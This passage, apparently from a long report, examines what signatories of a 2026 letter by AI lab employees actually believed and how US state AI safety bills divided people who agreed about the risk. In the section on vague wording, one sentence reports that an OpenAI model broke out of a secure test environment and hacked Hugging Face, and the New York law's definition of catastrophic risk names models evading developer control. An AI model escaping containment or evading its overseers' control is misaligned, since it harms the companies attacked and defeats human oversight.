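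Most of them also didn't share the letter's fear of losing control of civilisation. Struckman and Kupiec report that a large majority didn't expect the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter describe. "Doomsday is not upon us," Vardi told them, and he preferred to talk about present dangers such as phishing emails. Others brought up misinformation, lost jobs, people's attachment to chatbots and the concentration of power. James Koppel, a software researcher, was an exception, arguing that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it has even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity.

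These signatories wanted attention from developers, regulators or the public. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Reiner hoped the letter would give companies a justification for being cautious. All of them thought that AI was moving too fast, and none would leave it entirely to the free market, but their remedies differed widely. Koppel thought it unsafe to develop anything more powerful than GPT-4. Perilli had signed a demand that OpenAI stop training bigger models, yet said he didn't want OpenAI "to stop doing what it's doing".

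Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist, said that nobody agrees with everything in an open letter they sign: "You weigh it up." By that standard, a signature means that the signer would, on balance, rather the letter succeed than fail. Other people sign only if they accept every sentence. A reader of the list of signatories can't tell which standard a given person used.

Two people had the same objection to the 2025 statement, but only one signed it. A commenter on Tegmark's post, who had signed the 2023 extinction statement, would happily have signed the 2025 one if its only condition had been scientific consensus. The commenter refused because they didn't want polls to decide critical questions, and pointed out that the public had once opposed seat belts and the smallpox vaccine. Nate Soares of MIRI also thinks that progress shouldn't be subject to a public veto, but he signed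 and stated his objection in the comment beside his name.

Struckman and Kupiec admit that their sample is very small and biased. It consists of early signatories with public email addresses, many of whom the institute had approached personally, so it reveals little about the tens of thousands who signed later. People with reservations may also have been keener to talk to two students than people who simply agreed. Most of the interviews took place about a month after the letter was published, when it was clear that no company had paused, so signatories could easily say in hindsight that they had never expected a pause. The students mostly report their findings in phrases like "almost none" and "more than a few" rather than counts. Their paper shows that some people sign letters they largely disagree with, but it can't establish how common this is.

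The Future of Life Institute didn't dispute any of this. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, it wrote that some signatories disagreed with parts of the text and "that's OK". Apart from the experts it had consulted, no signatories had taken part in the drafting. Before the institute tightened its checks, pranksters or opponents had also added the names of some people who hadn't signed. The total is uncertain too. Struckman and Kupiec reported more than 50,000 signatures by May 2023, but the institute's page now lists 31,810.

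### What the 2026 signatories said in their comments

The 2026 comments are better evidence of what signatories think than the interviews, because people wrote them in their own words when they signed. akrolsmir's copy from 28 July lists 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 anonymous. It also contains 70 comments, 65 with a name and five without.

The commenters, about 6% of the signatories, are not a random sample because they chose to comment. Meta's employees account for 5% of the signatures but 20% of the comments, while Anthropic's account for 47% of the signatures and 31% of the comments. Anonymous signatories, almost a quarter of the list, wrote only 7% of the comments. People who simply agreed with the letter also had less reason to comment. Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed without a comment, may be one of them. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026)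 gives his whole reason for signing as "I agree with the statement".

Roughly fifteen commenters endorse having the option to slow down but leave open whether anyone should use it. Danny Sawyer, one of the most doubtful, signed despite thinking that a badly planned slowdown could do more harm than good. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, supports "greater optionality" to give societies time to prepare if AI moves faster than they can adapt. After a decade working in AI, Chan is still surprised by its progress every few months. Song, at Meta, calls deliberate pacing heavy-handed and possibly extreme. She thinks the world may never need it, and insists that building the capacity is a separate decision from using it.

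At least four commenters, including Klingner, go beyond the letter and want a slowdown itself, though their signatures look the same as Sawyer's on the list. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race" in order to survive. Gao's colleague David Clyde fears every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future, and Luke Bennett of Anthropic sees nothing to lose from one.

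Some commenters want a different remedy. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic thinks the risks to safety, jobs, democratic institutions and the environment are too serious to leave to voluntary commitments by companies. The letter contains no call for the binding rules she wants, so by signing it she endorsed much less than she would like. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI would start with laws that make developers disclose more about their training runs and internal use of AI. Grace Atwood of Anthropic explained that by "slow down" she meant the industry should put more of its effort into safety, not that research should proceed more slowly.

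About ten comments contain a reservation, usually about who would end up with power. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI is wary of regulatory capture and of governments in general, but signed because he thinks governments need to understand what is coming. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines objects that many pause proposals would concentrate control of AI, but signed hoping that early work would produce something better. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI fears that rules covering only public models would drive the most advanced work into private systems that outsiders can't inspect. An anonymous OpenAI employee wants an effort that isn't tied to any one country, although the letter they signed is a request to the US government.

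Many of the rest express concern without taking a position on the remedy. Teddy Lee of Anthropic wrote only that seat belts and speed limits save lives.

The comments show that the signatories hold incompatible views about what should happen next. They can't show how many hold each view, and the 1,064 people who signed without commenting might be either more or less united than the 70 who commented.

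### Signing in a personal capacity

Chan added that she was signing "in a personal capacity", and Mathieu Lariviere of Meta said he didn't speak for the company. The letter's website has a similar notice that the comments are personal and don't necessarily represent any company's views.

Such a notice tells readers not to treat an employee's opinion as the employer's. It also partly protects the employee, because a manager who disagrees can't complain that the employee misused the company's name. But the website lists nearly every signatory's employer, and often their job title, beside their name. The letter gets attention because its signatories build frontier models, so their jobs matter to readers even though the signatures are personal.

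The distinction is reasonably clear for an ordinary engineer, whose title indicates what the person knows rather than what the company thinks. It is much less clear for a chief executive. The list has Amodei as "CEO, Anthropic", and Mowshowitz records that Anthropic described the letter as "signed by our CEO" when endorsing it. OpenAI said in its own statement that the world may at some point need to pace AI development. Employees of either company who signed the letter were therefore agreeing with their employer, but those at Google or Meta couldn't be as sure of that.

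Anonymous signatures avoid publicity but are worth less to the organisers, because readers can't weigh the reputation of someone they can't identify. For the 2025 statement, Tegmark instead told worried employees they could write to him that they would sign if, say, five or ten others from their company did too, so nobody would have to go first. One OpenAI employee appears on the 2026 list as Roon, the name of his well-known pseudonymous account. He says he signed with his real name, but the organisers thought the pseudonym was cooler.

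### Why Barak refused one letter and signed another

Barak gave his reasons for refusing to sign the 2025 statement in a reply to Tegmark. He found the text vague and hard to put into practice. He wrote that there is no agreed definition of superintelligence, or of what it means to work on superintelligence as opposed to AI in general. He also expected a ban to make things worse. He thinks that transparency is essential for AI to go well, and that a ban would probably drive companies or countries to develop it in secret.

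Supporters of the statement usually told people who hesitated that anyone who agrees with the text can sign it and use the 600-character comment to explain what they do and don't mean. One signer worried that the wording would make superhuman AI sound acceptable once there was some consensus and public support, but signed because they agreed with the statement "as worded" and explained the worry in a comment. This works for people who accept the text but fear that readers will take it to mean more. It doesn't help Barak, who rejected the prohibition itself, because his comment would have contradicted the statement he was signing.

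Another commenter replied that Barak had assumed the statement called for a law, though it doesn't mention one. Scientists halted some genetic engineering experiments around the time of the 1975 Asilomar conference without any legislation, and journalists mostly don't name victims of sexual assault because their profession disapproves. This is a fair point about how norms work, but "prohibition" is a strong word for a norm, and a person who signs a call for a prohibition should expect legislators to take the word literally.

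Tegmark's own defence was that definitions can wait. He argued that campaigners called for a ban on child labour before anyone had settled exactly who was a child or what counted as labour. Ball answered that child labour is far easier to regulate. Timing also weakens the comparison, because an inspector can shut down a factory after finding children in it, whereas a ban on superintelligence has to take effect before superintelligence exists. The ban must therefore apply to the work leading up to it, and Barak said nobody could define that work.

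Barak left no comment when he signed in 2026, so we can only infer his reasons. However, his earlier objections don't apply to the new letter. Funding research on how to verify a slowdown doesn't require a definition of superintelligence, and tools for monitoring AI development would make secrecy harder. The new letter is also vague. Lauren Deason of Meta signed it with the remark that people need much more clarity about what pacing the frontier would mean. But vagueness is safer in a research programme than in a prohibition, because researchers can work out the details before anybody has to obey them.

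### The cost of vague wording

Mowshowitz published Soares's clause-by-clause criticism of the 2026 letter and replied to it. Soares mainly complained that the letter softens the danger. The letter opens by saying that AI could help create a much better future but that this "is not guaranteed". Soares asked readers to imagine engineers who disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2% or a 90% chance of collapse, and who began a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring. The authorities would close such a bridge at once. Mowshowitz agreed that the opening sentence was the weakest in the letter and was sad that it wasn't stronger.

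The phrase "to realize AI's potential" annoyed Soares even more, since AI also has the potential to kill everyone. Mowshowitz thought this objection was too harsh, though he would have preferred "potential upside".

Soares's most serious criticism is of the words "address emerging risks", which he suspects mean one thing to the public and another to the signatories. A member of the public might think of models that sometimes break out of a secure test environment and hack another company, as an OpenAI model had recently done to the AI company Hugging Face, while a signatory might think of machines that improve themselves, build their own factories and crowd humanity off the planet. Both can approve of the sentence, but the member of the public doesn't learn what the signatory fears. Mowshowitz didn't deny this. He wrote that the wording is deliberately as ambiguous as possible, and he considers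 that the right decision.

Soares offered a replacement, in which society "may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". He argued that the words "may need" already protect a signatory from claiming too much. Mowshowitz strongly preferred this version but still backed the drafters, because the word "stop" would have lost them a lot of signatures. Soares had also dismissed security measures and oversight as useless against a superintelligence. Mowshowitz replied that they are necessary even if they aren't sufficient, and that people will often agree to a necessary step first and discover later that they need to go further. He thought the letter said about as much as it could without losing important names.

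Nobody has tested that claim by showing a stronger text to the same people. The 2025 statement gives it some support, since Amodei, Barak and Ball did not sign a demand for a ban but later signed a request for tools. Soares was glad the letter existed and thankful for the work behind it. Much of his disagreement with Mowshowitz is about whether a letter should mainly inform the public or build a coalition, though a text that does one well will usually do the other less well.

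Vague wording also makes a letter easy to misreport. Fortune (2026) accurately described the letter as requesting tools to slow AI down "if it ever becomes necessary". Stan (2026) did too, in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, on the day the letter came out. But CNN reported, in a story that ABC11 ran as *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), that the employees had urged the government to slow AI so that safety measures could catch up. Gao and Clyde want that, but the letter doesn't request it, and Hadfield, who thinks the pace isn't dangerous yet, didn't endorse a slowdown by signing.

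Reporters could make this mistake without being hostile. The letter mentions buying time and companies that can't slow down alone, and in everyday English, pacing a runner can mean speeding them up or holding them back. Mowshowitz also accuses opponents of ignoring, knowingly or not, the difference between preparing for a slowdown and demanding one. His follow-up, *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares the signatories to parents who want to wait a day before ordering any more Christmas presents, and their critics to children who refuse to wait until February.

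A letter's specific demand can also be used against people who never supported it. When the pause letter came out, Mowshowitz thought it deeply flawed but was pleased that it existed. By 2025 he regarded that reaction as a mistake. He wrote that people had for years used the letter to mock anyone who warned about advanced AI, by claiming that they must have wanted a pause in 2023 or must want one now. Most of the people mocked had never wanted a pause, and some, like Mowshowitz, had refused to sign.

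A signature also shows only what someone agreed with on the day they signed. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is second on the 2026 list. Six weeks later, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". His signature doesn't show whether he already believed this in July or came to believe it over the summer.

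## How specific bills divided people who agreed about the risk

People who agree about the risk can still disagree about who should enforce a law, what the penalties should be and when it should take effect. A bill has to settle these details, which the signatories of a letter can leave for later because it has no legal force. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI. A year later the center was co-sponsoring SB 1047, a California bill meant to prevent AI catastrophes. OpenAI and Google opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and concluded that the bill would probably do more good than harm.

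### What SB 1047 required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and aimed to stop them from causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. A developer would have had to publish a safety plan, test the model and take reasonable care to prevent such a disaster. The developer would also have needed annual outside audits and the ability to shut the model down promptly (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The bill protected employees who reported dangers. It let developers choose their own precautions and gave private citizens no right to sue. The law professor Peter Salib stresses both of these features in his defence of the bill, *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (Salib, 2025).

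The center co-sponsored the bill with Encode Justice, a youth group, and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit. Elon Musk backed it, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and two smaller technology companies, Notion and Imbue. Its opponents included Meta, OpenAI, Google, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House. Opponents published a poll whose wording made the bill sound ruinous. People from both sides then agreed on fairer wording, and Californians polled with it favoured the bill by 62% to 25%. The bill passed the State Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the State Senate by 29 to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

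Two days later an advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy, called Newsom "the lone dissenter" from a bipartisan consensus. Its evidence in *The Need for AI Safety Has Bipartisan Consensus at the Highest Ranks* (Center for AI Policy, 2024) included a United Nations speech by President Biden and a social media post in which Ivanka Trump recommended an essay about superintelligence. Neither quoted remark mentions SB 1047, and twenty-four legislators had also voted against the bill.

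### The objections and the replies

Some opponents of SB 1047 didn't believe in the danger. *Stop Losing on AI Liability*, a post calling for federal law to override state bills like this one, calls the bill's supporters extremists motivated by "doomsday scenarios". Critics who accept the danger are more puzzling. Salib names three, Dean Ball, Alan Rozenshtein and Kevin Frazier, who he says all believe that AI could soon cause large-scale disasters and that targeted rules are needed. Yet Ball and Rozenshtein criticised SB 1047, and Frazier opposed a similar bill in New York, the RAISE Act.

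The most common complaint about SB 1047 was that it regulated AI models when it should have regulated their applications. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher whom *Stop Losing on AI Liability* quotes, made this case by comparing a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If the law held motor makers responsible for bombs, they would stop making useful motors. Supporters replied that a terrorist group that adapts a model won't obey California's rules about applications, so the developer is the only party the law can reach in time. The comparison also leaves out their greatest fear, that a model, unlike a motor, might teach someone to build the bomb.

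Newsom gave a version of this objection when he vetoed the bill. He said it would apply strict standards to models because of their size, without properly considering whether they were used in high-risk settings, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). He added that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. This exasperated supporters, who had limited the bill to the largest models to reassure people worried about small companies. Newsom had a point, because size is only a rough guide to danger. But a year later he signed SB 53, which also selects models by the computing power used to train them. Either he had changed his mind about size or he could accept a crude threshold when the duties were lighter.

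Ball and Rozenshtein also thought California was the wrong government to act. Most frontier developers are based there, so its rules would in effect cover the whole country. The two worried that California's view of the right trade-off between risk and innovation might not be representative, and they wanted Congress to bar states from regulating AI and set a single national standard. Salib answered that no state had a law on catastrophic AI risk yet, so the first one couldn't conflict with any others. Other states could then copy it, and if they passed incompatible laws, Congress could still override them.

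Events have partly supported both sides. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois now all have laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. This is roughly the copying that Salib predicted, but New York gives developers less time than California to report an incident, and Illinois requires audits that the other two don't.

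Other critics worried about the bill's effect on open models, whose trained parameters ("weights") anyone can download and modify. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that the bill's "kill switch" would cripple open-source AI, because a developer can't switch off copies running on other people's computers. The final text only required developers to be able to shut down the copies they controlled, and it transferred responsibility for an adapted model to anyone who spent more than $10 million adapting it. These provisions addressed the kill switch objection, but the original developer still had to take reasonable care over what strangers might foreseeably do with its model. A cautious company might have decided not to release its largest model, which some people would see as damage to open research and others as a sign that the bill was working.

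Lawyers worried about how the bills were worded and how they would be enforced. Frazier objected that the RAISE Act didn't make clear what terms such as "appropriate" and "unreasonable" required. He also objected that the attorney general had too few resources to enforce it well, that there might not be enough qualified auditors, and that its fines could be too small for a large company and too large for a start-up. Ball and Rozenshtein had made mostly similar points about SB 1047. Salib doesn't deny any of this, but replies that every law contains vague terms and every regulator has a limited budget. A broad standard can even be better than a precise rule when nobody knows yet which precautions work best, because the standard can keep up with the science. He also points out that the drafters of SB 1047 had responded to complaints about vagueness, for example by excluding cases in which a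 model merely repeated information available elsewhere online.

The last objection was that it was too soon to legislate. Methods for testing dangerous abilities were immature in 2024, and a law could have committed companies to bad ones. Anthropic replied, in its August 2024 letter to Newsom, that its work with biological and cyber experts suggested serious misuse might be possible in as little as one to three years. Two years later, the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's auditing bills partly because national and international standards were still developing, Xinhua reports. Standards for a technology that changes this quickly may always be under development, so a critic who makes this objection ought to say what would count as ready.

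### Positions between yes and no

Lobbyists in California can support a bill, oppose it, support it if amended, or oppose it unless amended. Anthropic took the "support if amended" position in July 2024. It objected to letting the state punish companies for inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred, and to creating a new agency to oversee frontier models.

In August legislators dropped the agency and restricted the attorney general's power to seek penalties before a disaster. They also replaced a demand for "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with the more familiar legal duty of reasonable care. Anthropic then wrote to Newsom that the bill was "substantially improved" and that its benefits likely outweighed its costs. Anthropic said companies like itself could manage the burden of compliance, but it wasn't certain of its overall judgement and still found parts of the bill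 concerning.

| Position on SB 1047 | Who took it | What could have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Support, with misgivings | Musk, who called it a tough call | Evidence that the bill would do more harm than he expected |
| Support if amended | Anthropic in July 2024 | The amendments it had listed |
| Benefits likely outweigh costs | Anthropic in August 2024 | Proof that its remaining concerns were serious |
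| Oppose, and suggest something else | Ball, after the veto | A narrower bill on audits, whistleblowers or transparency |
| Oppose, and leave it to Congress | OpenAI | A federal law |

Anthropic's approach let the drafters bargain, because they knew which changes would win its support. It also had a drawback for anyone who thought the original bill was right. A penalty that mostly applies after a catastrophe deters a company only if the company takes the catastrophe seriously beforehand, and a fine can't undo deaths. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill after the amendments. The concessions won over one frontier developer but didn't prevent the veto.

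### How a public computing cluster joined a safety bill

SB 1047 also included a plan for CalCompute, a publicly owned computing cluster where academics and others could train AI models without raising money from investors. The idea came from Economic Security Project Action, which wants the benefits of AI to be widely shared, and the bill combined that group's proposals with those of the safety groups.

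Bills often grow like this. A sponsor who lacks votes or allies adds something that another group wants, which gives that group a reason to lobby for the whole package. But legislators can't vote for only part of a bill. Suppose a legislator thinks the safety rules would do good, but not enough to justify the public money the cluster would waste. That legislator votes no, and a journalist who reads the roll call records an opponent of AI safety. A legislator who cares only about the cluster votes yes and is recorded as a supporter.

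Most of the bill was meant to make the development of powerful AI more careful, while CalCompute, its proposed computing cluster, would have helped more people build AI. A person could consistently want both, but someone who hoped the bill would slow AI development had some reason to dislike the cluster. This doesn't seem to have decided the outcome, since the objections that got the most attention were about models, liability and the role of the state. After the bill failed, Wiener included a consortium to plan the cluster in SB 53, which Newsom signed.

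After the veto, Ball proposed breaking SB 1047 into smaller pieces, with audits, whistleblower protection and transparency considered separately. He thought that if the AI safety community put real effort into any one of them, "something sensible would emerge." Separate bills would have made it much easier to see who objected to what. But supporters of each measure would have had less reason to help the others, and each bill would have needed its own majority.

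### The bills that came after the veto

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Unlike SB 1047, it doesn't require a shutdown capability or annual audits, or make developers liable for failing to take reasonable care against a catastrophe. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed.

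These omissions are the obvious explanation for Newsom's change of position, but not the only one. Raemon, a commenter on Moses's overview, wonders whether the veto let Newsom present himself as a defender of innovation and then sign a weaker bill as if it were his own idea. Raemon also suggests that the politics may have changed. In September 2026 Newsom went further, ordering state agencies to develop recommendations on kill switches, mandatory independent verification and auditors who work inside the companies. Two of those closely resemble requirements in the bill he vetoed.

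State senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 won over some of SB 1047's critics by being voluntary. It lets the state approve independent organisations to check AI systems, but no developer has to use one. If someone later sues a developer, an audit is relevant to liability but doesn't settle it. In 2025 Fathom, a nonprofit co-sponsor of the bill, published a letter of support from AI scholars and experts. The signatories included Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, who had been an early and outspoken critic of SB 1047, as Politico reported in *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes*. Others had stayed out of the earlier fight. Politico attributes their support to the bill being less far-reaching than SB 1047, and the clearest difference is that SB 1047 was compulsory. Hammond could therefore support outside testing while objecting to SB 1047.

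OpenAI's position also shifted. Its main public argument against SB 1047 had been that the federal government should regulate frontier safety. In September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813, OpenAI said it supported that bill and another that creates a register of AI auditors. It also urged Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements based on what a model can do, Xinhua reports. OpenAI can evidently accept state laws that require little of it, so it probably objected to more in SB 1047 than a state regulating frontier safety. The company may also have changed its mind as its models became more capable.

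New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Frazier criticised that version and Salib defended it. The bill covered companies that spent at least $100 million on training, and required "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of a disaster that killed over 100 people or did over $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could seek penalties of between $10 million and $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53.

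The amended law mostly requires disclosure. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must register with the state and publish a safety framework, and every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model contributing to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries by "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The maximum fine is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

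According to *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had lobbied against RAISE for a year but expressed support about a month after Hochul signed it. New York City council members asked pointed questions about this at a hearing in October 2026. The amendments explain at least some of the change, since the companies had fought a bill with a duty to prevent unreasonable risk and then welcomed a law that mainly requires paperwork. OpenAI and Anthropic also told the New York Times that having similar rules in two large states was good. Whatever its reasons, though, a company gives up almost nothing by supporting a law that has already passed.

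Congress has argued about whether to bar states from regulating AI, which is called federal preemption. In 2025 Republican leaders twice failed to attach preemption to legislation that Congress had to pass, and President Trump then signed an executive order asking for a "minimally burdensome" national framework, as Toscano and Stone (2026) recount in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*. Their survey found that 62% of American voters think states should be free to regulate how businesses and households use AI. They tried to word the questions neutrally, but they work with the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns against preemption.

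A person can support preemption because they want one strong national law or because they want no law. This difference mattered in practice in June 2026, when the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft that combined the two main demands. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of the main frontier developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). As with CalCompute, the measures came as a package, so someone who wanted the audits had to decide whether they were worth three years without new state laws, and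 a "no" vote wouldn't have revealed which part they disliked.

| Measure | Who moved, and the likely reason | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Anthropic, after legislators cut enforcement before any harm | Dead since Newsom's veto in 2024 |
| SB 53 | Newsom, once the bill was mainly about disclosure | In force since January 2026 |
| SB 813 | Hammond and OpenAI, because audits are voluntary | Law since September 2026; criteria for approving auditors due in May 2027 |
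| RAISE Act | The main developers, after the law became mainly about disclosure | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; the attorney general has set up an enforcement unit |
| Federal preemption | Trahan, a Democrat, in exchange for audits | No statute; the Justice Department has a task force that targets state AI laws |

Illinois went further than California or New York in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed a law requiring annual independent audits of major frontier developers (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks this could lead to a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

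California legislators introduced several stronger bills in December 2026. SB 27 would limit how much computing power developers can devote to using AI for AI research, delay the use of new models for that purpose, and potentially cap the speed of progress. Zvi Mowshowitz endorses it in *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) but writes that he wouldn't have done so a year earlier, because he would have feared clumsy or overly aggressive enforcement. He still sees that risk, but he changed his mind because he now thinks AI systems may be less than a year from improving themselves and no longer expects Congress to act in time.

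### Dean Ball, from critic to signatory

Ball has written so much about AI bills that he is a good test of whether a person can oppose them without abandoning the goal of AI safety. In 2024 he repeatedly criticised SB 1047 and, with Rozenshtein, called for Congress to preempt all state AI regulation. After the veto, though, he described the AI safety movement as "a long-term friend" of people who want technology to improve the world. He warned it against allying with unions and anti-misinformation campaigners, whom he saw as hostile to AI in general.

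In 2025 Ball advised the White House on AI and was the main staff drafter of the administration's AI Action Plan. After leaving, he credited the drafters of SB 53 with respecting technical reality and showing some restraint. The bill included transparency and whistleblower protection, two of the three measures he had proposed after the veto. The third was auditing, and Ball's *Biography* lists him as a policy fellow at Fathom, the group behind McNerney's bill on that subject.

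That October Dean Ball attacked the call to ban superintelligence, and in July 2026, by then at OpenAI, he signed the request for tools to pace AI development. Three months later he told a Harvard audience that the AI industry had a "silent consensus" that machines will inevitably replace people as the driving force in society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he urged the audience to reject this view, and said people hold it "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," not because they think it is good.

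One reading is that Ball's position hardly changed. He opposed duties that he thought nobody could define, especially when a single state imposed them. The 2026 letter avoids both problems because it imposes no duties and is a request to the federal government. It also fits his preference for finding out how to do something before requiring it. A less generous reading is that he signed because he had joined a company that endorsed the letter. The first reading seems better supported, since not all his colleagues at OpenAI signed and he had backed a milder bill before he worked there. But his employer's interests now match his stated views, so his signature is weaker evidence of what he believes than his support for SB 53.

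### Is opposing every bill the same as opposing the goal?

Salib published his criticism of Ball, Rozenshtein and Frazier in June 2025, while RAISE was awaiting Hochul's signature. He calls them among the most honest and incisive writers on the subject and doesn't accuse them of bad faith, but he argues that their objections "tip easily into fully general objections" that would apply to any law. Someone who rejects bills for being somewhat vague, imperfectly enforced or tougher on small companies will reject every bill, and the result is the same as if they didn't want regulation.

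Salib argued that a critic who rejects a state bill and asks for federal action instead should be able to describe a better law and have reason to expect Congress to offer it. He thought the three critics hadn't shown much of either. The Trump administration was openly hostile to safety regulation, and the preemption clause then before Congress would have blocked state rules for ten years without replacing them with federal safety rules. He also noted that language models had gone from useless curiosities to elite programmers in four years. Anyone who, like Salib, expects dangerous systems soon should be less willing to wait for a better bill.

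The critics' best reply is that a bad law can block a better one. Legislators who have passed an AI safety bill may feel that they have dealt with the problem, and voters may stop asking for further action. Newsom worried about this false sense of security. Companies also build departments around existing rules and then resist new ones. Salib's prediction that other states would copy RAISE supports the critics too, because those states would also copy any mistakes in it.

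A critic who would reject a bill in the hope of a better one has to show that the better one is likely enough to justify the risk of getting no law. Suppose no law is worth 0, the bill on offer 6 and a better bill 10. Let *p* be the chance of getting the better bill if legislators reject the present one, and *r* the chance that the better bill later replaces the present one if they pass it. Rejecting is worth 10*p* and passing is worth 6 + 4*r*. Even if passing the bill rules out any improvement (*r* = 0), rejecting it makes sense only when *p* is above 60%. With *p* at 80% and *r* at 10%, rejecting is better, by 8 to 6.4. With *p* at 20%, rejecting is worth only 2, while passing is worth at least 6. This threshold doesn't apply if the bill on offer would be worse than no law, because its value is then below zero and even a small *p* justifies rejecting it.

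Events since 2024 give some support to each side. SB 1047 was vetoed, but California passed SB 53 into law exactly a year later. Some of SB 1047's supporters had warned technology companies that the next bill would be much harsher and written by people who disliked them. The first law to follow was narrower, so critics who wanted a narrower law got one by waiting. A supporter would answer that California spent a year without any law and then got one without audits or a shutdown requirement, and that legislators are still trying to add the missing parts. Mowshowitz says another new bill, AB 1, brings SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place."

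So far, the first laws have not blocked later ones, as some feared they would. California added SB 813 after SB 53 and is now considering much stronger bills, and Illinois passed its audit requirement after seeing what the other two states had done. But these first laws were light, and a heavier one might have created more resistance to changing it. Salib's forecast that Congress wouldn't pass an AI safety law soon has been correct so far.

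### Telling principled opposition from evasion

Critics show their motives more reliably by naming an acceptable alternative before anyone proposes it than by opposing a single bill, because the former is hard to fake. In 2024 Ball listed audits, whistleblower protection and transparency as measures he would accept, and he later spoke well of a bill containing two of them. Anthropic published the amendments it wanted and changed its assessment once legislators had made most of them. If either had then raised new objections, observers would have had good reason to doubt the original ones.

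The alternative also has to be achievable. People who say "Congress should do this" are making a real proposal if they are working on a federal bill and can say what it should contain. They are in effect proposing to wait if they support a ten-year ban on state laws with no federal rules to replace them.

It helps to ask whether an objection would apply to any law. A critic who says that a regulator lacks money or that a term is unclear may be right, but should be able to say how much money or which definition would be enough. Ng's motor analogy is harder to address with an amendment, because it applies to every law aimed at models. Someone who holds that view can still be sincere about the risk if they support some rule on applications that would stop the disasters in question.

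Finally, the alternative should require the critic to give something up. Hammond's support for SB 813 shows that he doesn't oppose all outside testing, but frontier developers give up little by supporting a voluntary scheme. 張 reports that at the October 2026 hearing in New York, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta wouldn't commit to holding back a model that had not passed independent safety tests, and mostly avoided saying whether they should be legally liable for harm. They may have had defensible reasons, since it matters a great deal who writes the tests, but they could have said which tests they would accept and from whom.

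## Backing a goal while keeping a distance from organisations and leaders

Frontier developers earn money from the systems that safety laws would restrict, so people have a reason to check those companies' claims about safety. But rejecting a claim only because of its source is a mistake called the genetic fallacy. An example is arguing that AI can't escape human control because Elon Musk's foundation gave money to the Future of Life Institute, which published a letter about that risk. The institute's funding doesn't affect whether AI can escape control.

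A company's word is weak evidence for a claim if the company would have said the same thing even if the claim were false. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer's safety test is adequate. An independent auditor would approve an adequate test 80% of the time and an inadequate one 20% of the time, so the auditor's approval should raise her estimate to 63%. The developer would approve its own test 95% of the time if it was adequate and 80% of the time if it wasn't, so the developer's approval should raise her estimate only to 34%.

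Ruth's estimate therefore stays about where it started, and she has no reason to lower it. But if the developer says its own test is *inadequate*, her estimate should fall to about 10%, just as it would if the auditor had said so. Both are four times as likely to say this when the test is inadequate as when it is adequate.

It isn't always clear which statements go against a company's interest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly, which seems to go against his company's commercial interest. He also says people accuse the company of hype and regulatory capture when it warns about AI. Warning that a product is dangerously powerful can advertise it, and strict rules can hurt smaller rivals more. When a statement might either help or harm the speaker's interests, it is better to examine the argument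 than to guess why the speaker made it.

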